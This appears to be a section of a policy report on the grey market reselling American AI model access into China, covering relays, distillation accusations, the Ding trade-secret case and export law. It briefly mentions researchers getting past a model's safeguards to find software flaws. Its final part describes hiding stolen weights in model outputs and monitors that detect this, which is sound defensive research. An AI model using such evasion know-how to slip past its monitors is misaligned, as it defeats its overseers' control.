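When neither motive would have been enough alone, the opposite error occurs. The transfers stop if either the quarrel or the payments end, so whichever ends first looks like the whole explanation. Telling these cases apart requires observing the supplier without each motive in turn, while everything else stays the same. History seldom provides both situations, and if they come ten years apart, the supplier may have a different government by the second.

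Sellers also invent explanations. A government caught arming a rival of the United States may blame a greedy businessman, because a smuggling scandal does it less harm than admitting the transfer was policy. A businessman on trial at home may claim he was serving his country. Analysts can give less weight to statements that help the speaker and more to those that hurt the speaker. But a statement that a greedy seller and a loyal one would be equally likely to make does not help tell their motives apart.

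Some people come to believe the false explanations they invent for their actions. A factory director who has spent ten years persuading himself that his exports made the country safer will say so in court and in his memoirs, and will have written it in his diary too.

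## Who sells American AI models into China, and why?

Resellers of American AI models advertise, so they leave more public evidence than most of the sellers described so far. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, but *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who promote Claude and ChatGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram, and take payment in yuan. According to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business.

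American companies also sell directly and lawfully to some Chinese firms through subsidiaries in Singapore. Money is the obvious motive in both trades. But American officials say the main buyers are part of an organised effort to catch up with the United States, so the buyers' aims may be quite different from the sellers'.

### The people in the chain

Chinese developers call these services "transfer stations", and English-language writers often call them relays. A relay is a server outside China that takes a customer's request, passes it to the American company under one of the relay's own accounts and sends back the answer. The company sees only the relay. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, gives the fullest description of the trade. (Tokens are the fragments of words by which AI companies measure and charge for use.)

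Merchants at the top of the supply chain open or acquire accounts in bulk, and others provide the phone numbers and payment cards that go with them. Relay operators buy the accounts and sell access to individual programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic shuts down one operator, the account merchants and customers remain, and a replacement soon connects them again.

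Some of the accounts come from Indonesia, where Anthropic does offer Claude. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed people whom brokers had paid to open accounts and complete identity checks. One woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar, which she said was 3 percent of her monthly income. A student who recruited about 20 others kept 20,000 rupiah for each job they finished. Neither knew who would use the accounts.

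These account holders are among the clearest examples of a profit motive. They had no idea whom the transfer would strengthen, so they could not have had a strategic motive. A sociologist whom Cheng interviewed said that people doing informal work in Indonesia often ask few questions about who is paying.

The way relay operators run their businesses suggests that they aren't motivated by patriotism, although some could be, since they know where their customers are.

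### How a discount of 90 percent can pay

According to Qian, relays commonly charge one yuan (about 14 US cents) for usage that would cost a dollar at the official rate. Some charge much less. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) compared 49 relays and found median discounts of 94.1 to 97.8 percent at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

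A relay can profit at these prices because its own costs can be very low. The prices are therefore weaker evidence of a strategic subsidy than they would be if a government were selling missiles. Subscriptions explain part of the low cost. Suppose a subscription costs $200 a month and allows usage that would cost $2,000 at the pay-as-you-go rate. Most subscribers use only a fraction of their allowance, and the AI company sets its price accordingly. A relay that divides one subscription among enough customers to use all of it can charge them $300 in total, 15 percent of the pay-as-you-go rate, and still make $100.

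Other accounts cost even less. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports research by Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for security threats. The research found that account sellers exploit promotional offers and possibly stolen credentials. In all these cases, the American company or the victim of any theft pays for the discount, so no one in Beijing has to.

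A relay can also save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for this at CISPA, a German centre for information security, in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They identified 17 resale services used in 187 academic papers and examined three in depth. The three offered 24 endpoints, each advertised as a particular model. Zhang and colleagues sent every endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting.

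Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model poorly. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on servers whose models they knew, it was right 96 percent of the time and wrongly flagged a server that was running the advertised model 3 percent of the time. At that rate, about one of the eleven would be a false alarm.

Not all eleven look like cheating, though. Of the eighteen endpoints that claimed to provide American models, seven failed the test. Two that claimed to be GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, and one that claimed to be GPT-4o-mini matched another, Qwen2.5-7B. The other four matched a larger or newer model from the right company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller would gain nothing by making that substitution, so careless routing or a mistake in the test is more likely. Zhang and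 colleagues stress that a match is evidence, but not proof, of which model is running, and that it does not establish what the operator intended.

Customers can get poor service even from resellers that pass the fingerprint test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 percent through each of the three resellers, all of which passed the test for that model. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. The three results are so close that the resellers may have been buying from the same wholesaler, which would fit the layered market that Qian describes.

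Selling Chinese researchers a small Chinese model under the name GPT-5 is good evidence of a profit motive, because a relay operator trying to strengthen Chinese AI would be unlikely to do it. But this evidence covers only three services. For the other 14, Zhang and colleagues report only who runs them and how long they last. Anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 services, only one of the 17 has a valid corporate registration, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared.

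Relay operators can also earn money from their customers' data. Every request and answer passes through the relay, so the operator can keep a copy. Qian writes that these logs may have become a commodity that people buy for purposes ranging from model training to targeted fraud. Qian is right to be cautious, because an operator who advertises cheap access has every reason to hide the sale of his customers' code. The logs would be valuable for training, because a skilled programmer's questions paired with Claude's answers are much like the data a laboratory collects when it distils a model.

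### Counting relays and following payments

Team Cymru scanned for eight days and confirmed 10,867 relays. Its count later passed 80,000, though some of that increase may come from further searching rather than market growth. The relays ran on 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 percent of them. Nearly all of the first 10,867 used one of two programs that a single developer had published free on GitHub. The newer program has 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell access to AI models through relays and two that sell accounts.

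The sponsorships suggest an industry with its own suppliers and advertisers. A secret state programme would hardly need sponsorships, though a laboratory could still buy from the same industry.

Team Cymru also measured traffic over eight days in late August 2026. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one cluster of 304 relays in the United States, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. But they could not read the requests or the answers, and they acknowledged they could not confirm whether any of it was distillation.

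The ratio of uploads to downloads is weak evidence of distillation. Coding assistants send the model the relevant files and the conversation so far with each request, so ordinary programming also produces large uploads and short replies. A laboratory collecting long worked answers to short questions would download proportionally more, but one collecting examples of a model working through a large program would have about the same ratio as ordinary programmers.

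*How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reports that 40 of the 100 resale services the company surveyed accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models.

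Chainalysis suggests that buyers were hurrying to get the new capabilities, but says it cannot confirm the cause from its data. Laboratories do move this quickly. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But programmers and hobbyists also want to try a new model the week it comes out. Chainalysis also cannot see payments through WeChat and Alipay, which may come from a different kind of customer.

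Both companies sell services that help detect this kind of activity, so they have an interest in making the problem look large. To their credit, they stated the limits of their data.

### What American officials and companies allege

The accusations against Chinese laboratories have grown in number and scale over 2026.

| Accuser | Date | Accused | Figures given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
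| Anthropic | February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| White House | April 2026 | Foreign entities, mainly in China | Tens of thousands of proxy accounts |
| Anthropic, in a letter to a Senate committee | June 2026 | Alibaba | About 25,000 fraudulent accounts, nearly 29 million exchanges |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024 |

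Anthropic has the most direct evidence because it can read the requests. It says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched details attached to Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fit the company's published plans. If this is accurate, Anthropic is very unlikely to have mistaken hobbyists for these laboratories.

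The totals are weaker evidence, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer with a coding assistant could produce in a week or two. Anthropic therefore relies on the pattern of use, such as near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek, the best known of the three laboratories, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, and MiniMax for about four-fifths.

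Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, issued the White House memorandum on 23 April. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) records that it went to the heads of government departments and agencies. Asia Times quotes him describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" that use proxy accounts to avoid detection, though he conceded that the resulting models do not match the originals' full performance. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that he also promised to work with American AI companies to identify such activity.

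The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI goes furthest, contending that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The later cases postdate those in Anthropic's February account. The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

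The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development is plausible for the skills that distinguish one recent model from another, but not for everything a model knows. DeepSeek reports that the main training run of its V3 model used 14.8 trillion tokens. Five billion distilled tokens would be about one three-thousandth of that. But the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and follow instructions, use far less data, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal there.

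Some of the advisory's details also look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly extracted, though OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to download. These errors are a reason not to rely on any single claim in the advisory, but they do not refute the overall accusation, much of which matches what Anthropic found on its own systems.

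CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who called the American complaints a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry. The foreign ministry called them unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength.

### Qian's objection

Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that laboratories are only some of the customers in a much larger proxy trade, which also serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Most of these other buyers want to use Claude and have no plans to copy it. In Qian's view, Anthropic and the White House misread the market by treating the proxies as something a few laboratories designed to extract American models.

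The evidence for a broad market is strong. The academic papers that Zhang and colleagues found came mostly from institutions in places where companies restrict access, such as China. Of 92 research projects that used commercial language models, 21 relied on at least one of the resale services. Because the study began with academic papers, it cannot show what share of the whole market academics make up, but it establishes that many buyers had nothing to do with the laboratories.

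Qian's criticism is less fair to Anthropic than to the White House. Anthropic had already described resellers that served the laboratories alongside unrelated customers, which is roughly the market Qian describes, seen from the provider's side. The passages that reporters quoted from the Kratsios memorandum do not mention other customers. The agencies' September advisory, published four months after Qian's article, refers to a "gray market" of transfer stations that the laboratories use, so the two sides are closer than they were in the spring.

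They still disagree about how much of the relay traffic is distillation. Only the American companies could work out the share, and their published figures cover the campaigns they caught, not the rest of the traffic. People whose job is to look for distillation will naturally find a lot of it. Qian, who studied the sellers' public channels, would tend to see little, since laboratories do not discuss their purchases on Telegram.

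Qian reports that the Chinese government is not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models. Relays are technically illegal in China because AI services must register and pass a security assessment, but most small relays go unpunished, while larger ones face more risk. If Beijing had organised the relays to bring in American technology, the biggest and most useful ones should be the safest. The pattern looks more like ordinary tolerance of petty illegality, though the government may be happy to benefit from it.

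### Profit-seeking sellers and ambitious buyers

Both accounts can be true at once, and in at least three ways.

A laboratory may buy from a relay like any other customer. The reseller then resembles an engine-maker who supplies a drone factory for profit, except that the reseller may not know who the customer is.

A laboratory may also buy logs that a relay has collected from other customers. A student who uses Claude through the relay to debug a program would then contribute to a distilled model without knowing it, and the laboratory would send Anthropic no requests. The patterns Anthropic relies on, such as repeated prompts and coordinated accounts, would not appear, because the traffic would be genuine. If this trade is as common as Qian suspects, Chinese laboratories might learn more from American models than the accusations suggest, but organise less of it themselves.

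Finally, a laboratory may run fraudulent accounts itself. In that case, the only sellers in China are the merchants who supplied the accounts. The case against Moonshot, whose alleged accounts carried traces of its senior staff, seems partly to fit this pattern.

The small sums help explain why a reseller need not care which of these customers is buying. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of answers, at $15 per million tokens (Anthropic's 2025 price for output from its mid-range models), the official price would be $390,000, and a relay charging a tenth of that would take in $39,000. Counting the text of the requests could multiply these figures several times, but they would still be tiny compared with the cost of training an advanced model. The reseller's price is therefore almost unrelated to how much the buyer gains or the United States loses. In the decision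 formula, R is small, and E has little effect on the seller's decision.

A laboratory therefore has little need for the discount and uses a relay mainly to get around the ban, though a student may use one mainly for the discount.

The buyers' motives, like the sellers', may be commercial rather than strategic. MiniMax and Moonshot compete for customers, and copying a rival's best features is an ordinary commercial aim, even when they do it by fraud. The advisory alleges that MiniMax's staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write the company's software, which would make them ordinary customers as well. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to produce safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. That serves the state's censorship, but a Chinese company also has to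 satisfy the censors to stay in business.

The strategic interest is easier to attribute to the Chinese government, which wants capable domestic AI partly for military power. The agencies believe it probably knew of the distillation. Everyone from the Indonesian account holder to the laboratory was mostly pursuing money, but the government could still have got what it wanted from them.

### Lawful sales through Singapore

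Some Chinese companies can get American AI services through foreign subsidiaries, without a relay. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, and American export law did not forbid the sales.

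Feldman is mostly right that American AI companies themselves ban use of their models in China, although Chainalysis attributes the exclusion of Chinese users to the American government. The Commerce Department did restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, but it lifted the restrictions within weeks, and decisions about customers went back to the companies.

Google says it permits services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI lets some Chinese-owned companies use its services in places where it can enforce its protections, which excludes mainland China and Hong Kong. In June 2026 it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation.

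These sales are profit-driven. No third state is involved, and neither company has any evident wish to see China stronger. Quieter Soviet submarines did Toshiba Machine no harm, but OpenAI and Google face direct competition from models distilled from their own. They therefore bear part of E themselves and have a commercial reason to watch their customers, as OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba's users suggests. They have much less reason to worry about a customer whose use of their models helps the Chinese military but does not produce a rival product.

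Competition pulls the other way, as it did among Gheorghe's nuclear suppliers, because Google might serve any subsidiary that OpenAI turned down.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Since 5 September 2025, Anthropic has voluntarily barred any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the entity operates. Before then, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could use Anthropic's models. Firms in which Chinese companies hold 49 percent can still use them.

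In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. That was a substantial sum for a company whose revenue was running at about $5 billion a year when it introduced the ban. By Brooks and Wohlforth's test of accepting costs, the refusal counts for more than any company's statement about national security.

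Anthropic's refusal to serve subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies is not conclusive evidence of its motives, because the refusal may also have been profitable. It protects Anthropic's models from competitors, and a reputation for strictness may help the company sell to the American government. Outsiders cannot check the figure for lost revenue, which Anthropic had an interest in publicizing, or tell how much of that revenue it would have lost anyway once it began closing accounts for distillation. The rule probably reflects both concern about China and self-interest, and it is hard to say whether either motive alone would have been enough.

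The rule also did not keep out all of the excluded companies. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, July 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic was trying harder to detect them. Smaller firms without overseas offices can use the relays, so some of the revenue Anthropic gave up has probably gone to the resellers.

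## Does the law ask why the technology was sold?

Motive hardly matters under American export law. OpenAI's and Google's sales to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies, for example, were lawful whatever the reasons for them. Motive matters more when someone steals the technology.

### Export controls

An exporter has to establish what an item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* shows how much depends on the recipient. A company may be able to send a piece of technical information to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, but giving it to a South African in the United States can count as a "deemed export", and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal.

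The seller's knowledge matters too. Many ordinary goods need a licence only if the seller knows the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose, such as making missiles. The regulations treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Civil liability is strict, so a company can owe a penalty for a violation it never noticed. Only criminal liability, as in the chip-smuggling cases, requires proof that the defendant knew the law.

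Neither kind of liability depends on the seller's reasons. Someone who smuggles chips to China out of loyalty commits the same offence as someone who does it for a commission. In the decision formula, export law raises pC, the expected punishment, regardless of R and B. A judge may still consider motive at sentencing, and the government has its own reasons for granting licences, as it did with the H200.

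### Two kinds of theft

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 separates offences by purpose. Section 1832, on theft of trade secrets, applies to a thief who intends to economically benefit someone other than the owner. Section 1831, on economic espionage, applies to a thief who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, an organisation it controls or a person acting for it. Each count of theft carries a maximum penalty of 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. For economic espionage, the maximum is 15 years and $5 million.

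The two sections do not match the distinction between profit and strategy, because section 1831 depends on who benefits, whatever the thief's motive. An engineer who sells a secret to a foreign ministry purely for cash still commits economic espionage, because the engineer knows the ministry will benefit. An engineer who gives the same secret to a private Chinese company out of patriotism may have committed only the lesser offence.

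A theft can count as economic espionage even if the foreign government didn't ask for it. Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024) summarises the appeal of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer who took turbine secrets from General Electric while starting businesses in China. He had sought partnerships and money from Chinese government bodies and universities. Zheng argued that he had meant to benefit himself and not the Chinese state, but the appeals court found enough evidence that he intended to benefit the state as well. It upheld his conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage and his 24-month sentence.

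### The case against Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the systems that let thousands of chips operate as one supercomputer for training AI models. From May 2022 to spring 2023, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The secrets concerned chips and the software that runs them, and did not include any model weights.

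The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) offered evidence of both a commercial purpose and an intention to help the Chinese state.

| Date | Evidence | Purpose it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offers Ding a post as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock | Commercial |
| From December 2022 | Ding attends meetings to raise money for Rongshu | Commercial |
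| By May 2023 | He founds his own company, Zhisuan, and applies to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme | Commercial |
| November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and a company document proposes to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform | Commercial |
| November 2023 | A presentation for staff and potential investors cites national policies that promote AI | Benefit to the state |
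| December 2023 | His application to a Shanghai talent programme promises to help China match international computing power | Benefit to the state |
| December 2023 | A company memo plans sales to government agencies and universities | Benefit to the state, through sales |

Most of the evidence of benefit to the state is weak. A founder seeking investors or a government grant would praise national policy whether or not he cared about it, and the firm offering drone engines to Iran would have expressed outrage whether or not it was sincere. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China rather than use an opportunity it offered him. *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that he still let the espionage charges go ahead, because the memo showed an intention to provide services directly to government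 bodies.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, one of each for every category of secret. Chhabria then began to doubt the espionage verdicts because the uploads ended in spring 2023, while the evidence of dealings with the state came from that autumn and winter. Prosecutors answered that a jury could find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

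On 29 June 2026 the judge upheld Ding's theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He reasoned that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

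That phrase describes a profit motive, but a profit motive alone should not have been enough to acquit Ding, since a thief who knows that a foreign government will benefit is guilty whatever his reasons. Chhabria's earlier ruling suggests that the charges might have held if Ding had planned sales to city governments before he copied the files, but Chhabria's use of the word "merely" suggests otherwise. It remains unclear whether a thief who treats a foreign government as an ordinary customer benefits it in the legal sense.

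The ruling on timing is easier to defend. The job offer from Rongshu arrived less than a month after the first upload, so a jury could easily infer a commercial purpose. But a start-up often chooses its customers much later, so a plan in December 2023 to sell to government agencies is weak evidence of what its founder intended 18 months earlier.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought it did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. If the appeals court decides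 that a rational jury could have found that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, it can restore the espionage verdicts.

Ding's sentence is two days shorter than the one a court gave a defendant for conspiring to export AI chips. Economic espionage can bring a far longer sentence. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* cites the 15 years that Walter Liew received in 2014. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted even before Ding's acquittal that Chinese economic espionage prosecutions often succeed less than others under similar laws, because intent to benefit Beijing is hard to prove. The case Sidley describes ended in July 2026, when the Justice Department dropped its charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company.

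### Sanctions on those who benefit

The US government can sanction a foreign company without proving a thief's purpose. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect in January 2023, covers foreign people and companies that knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. On 19 October 2026, the State Department used it against Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

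The department said MiraclePlus had provided seed money in return for a stake in Zhisuan. According to the indictment, Ding signed away 7 percent of the company in such a deal, but MiraclePlus denies investing (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

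The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker called Operation Zero. Peter Williams, an Australian, had stolen eight "zero-day" exploits, which attack software through flaws that nobody has yet fixed, from the American defence contractor he worked for. He sold them to Operation Zero, which advertised the Russian government among its customers, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Williams pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets, the lesser offence, although his buyer openly resold to a state. The government could sanction the broker without proving either party's motive.

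### The 2025 rule on model weights

An employee who sold a laboratory's secret model weights would be stealing a trade secret, as Ding did. But the Act protects the owner of a secret, so it does not stop the owner from selling it.

The Biden administration tried to close this gap in January 2025, days before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations whose developers keep the weights private. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, which was sensible because a licence cannot keep China from getting a file that anyone can download.

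In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. An American company that sold closed weights to a private Chinese firm would therefore face mainly the general restrictions on embargoed countries, listed buyers and military uses. American companies have strong commercial reasons not to sell their weights, which may be why this gap has attracted less attention than chip exports.

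### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than the 2025 rule by sending Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, wherever that person was, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

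The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans that quickly, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both.

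Mayer Brown, which advises companies on export law, identifies several weaknesses in the legal case. The department had long held that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and its advisory opinions saying so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, are still on its website. The law defines controlled "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter did not name the item. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country.

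Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the department control remote access, arguing that Congress would not need a new law if the department already had this power. The bill is some evidence of this, but weaker than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about a power that an agency already has.

No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but the department withdrew the controls within days. If a judge decides there is nothing left to rule on, the department could send a similar letter to another company before any court has ruled on its authority.

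### Should access count as an export?

The argument for treating access as an export is that a buyer can get much of a model's value without owning it. A foreign intelligence service can use a model to find flaws in a bank's software without having the weights. Under the older reading, a company would need a licence to send that service some technical documents but not to let it question a model that could write better ones. A provider can also withdraw access later, but it cannot take back a server that has reached Hong Kong.

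Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could help a hostile user, but they oppose controls on models that are already in wide use. Customers build their work around these models, so if Washington can remove them overnight, foreign governments and companies have reason to switch to models they can run themselves, many of them Chinese. The ban also affected American laboratories, where up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born.

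Some of their evidence is less persuasive than their argument. The Chinese company Z.ai released a free model the day after the letter, and they present this as a response to it. Z.ai could have changed its advertising in a day, but it must have built the model beforehand. They also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that rise came before the letter, so price and openness are likelier causes than fear of American controls. The worry about trust is still reasonable, since a customer who lost Fable without warning has reason to rely on it less.

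A licence requirement would change lawful sales more than illicit ones. OpenAI or Google would need permission to serve a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which they can now choose to do, but most relay operators are beyond the reach of American courts. Strict liability would instead make the American provider liable when relay operators deceive it. That would give providers a reason to check customers more carefully, but careful checks might still miss people like the Indonesians who completed identity checks for a dollar, because they were real people using real documents.

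Mayer Brown suggests a narrower rule, under which the department would publish the technical features that make a model a concern and control every model that has them. The rule would still depend on what a model can do, not on why a company sells access to it. But developers would know in advance whether the rule covered their models, and a company could not escape it merely because no competitor had reported a flaw to officials.

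### Model outputs

Even if access is not an export, an answer from a model might be. Just Security's article argues that existing law covers technical information whatever its origin, so a missile guidance design is controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Its authors, working at the Law Reform Institute, asked models from four American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment. With help from an expert on arms export rules, they judged that every model had produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. Nobody built the equipment to check the answers, so the test shows that models can produce such material but not how useful it is.

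On this reading, the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model, because the foreign user is the recipient. The rules exempt public information, but a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and an answer to one user is not a publication. Deciding whether a document is controlled can take an expert hours, while a model answers millions of people whose nationality it cannot verify. The State and Commerce departments had issued no authoritative guidance when the article appeared, so a company could be liable for exports it had no practical way to detect.

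Controls on outputs would also miss most distillation. The rules apply to the content of each answer, so a laboratory could collect millions of answers to ordinary programming questions without ever receiving a controlled one. The House bill on model theft would cover this kind of extraction if Congress passed it.

A Chinese laboratory that buys a relay's stored logs would be even harder to prosecute. The American company may have no trade secret in answers it already gave to paying customers, and the relay operator who sold the logs may have broken only the company's terms of use.

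## How could a sale of model access or weights be detected?

Before anyone can prosecute, sanction or bargain with a seller, someone has to notice the sale. A sale of model access is much easier to notice than a sale of weights, because the seller has to keep providing access, while weights can be handed over once.

### A service and a file

Every request that a relay forwards passes through an account and a server on its way to the American provider, and somebody pays for the account each month, so a provider that misses the sale at first can still detect it later. Weights are a file, so the seller's work ends when the buyer has a copy. Chinese technicians had to stay in Pakistan until the centrifuges ran, but a buyer with enough chips and competent engineers can run a copied model without contacting the seller again. The seller can also sell the same file to someone else.

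Copying a model's weights may take time, which gives the owner a chance to catch the thief. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who controls the servers that answer users and hides fragments of the weights in the answers. If the servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the thief could steal a 1,000-gigabyte model in about a day. The paper proposes using separate, trusted machines to check whether the model would have produced each answer. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to hide data in. At that rate, stealing the 1,000-gigabyte model would take more than 200 days, and it might be out of date by then. The method would not detect an employee who copies the weights from storage.

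A company that checks answers continuously also risks false alarms. If each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a hundred independent checks have a 63 percent chance of at least one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The test failed to detect some leaks within 250 answers, but these carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. That may be too slow to steal a large model, but it could still be enough to steal a password.

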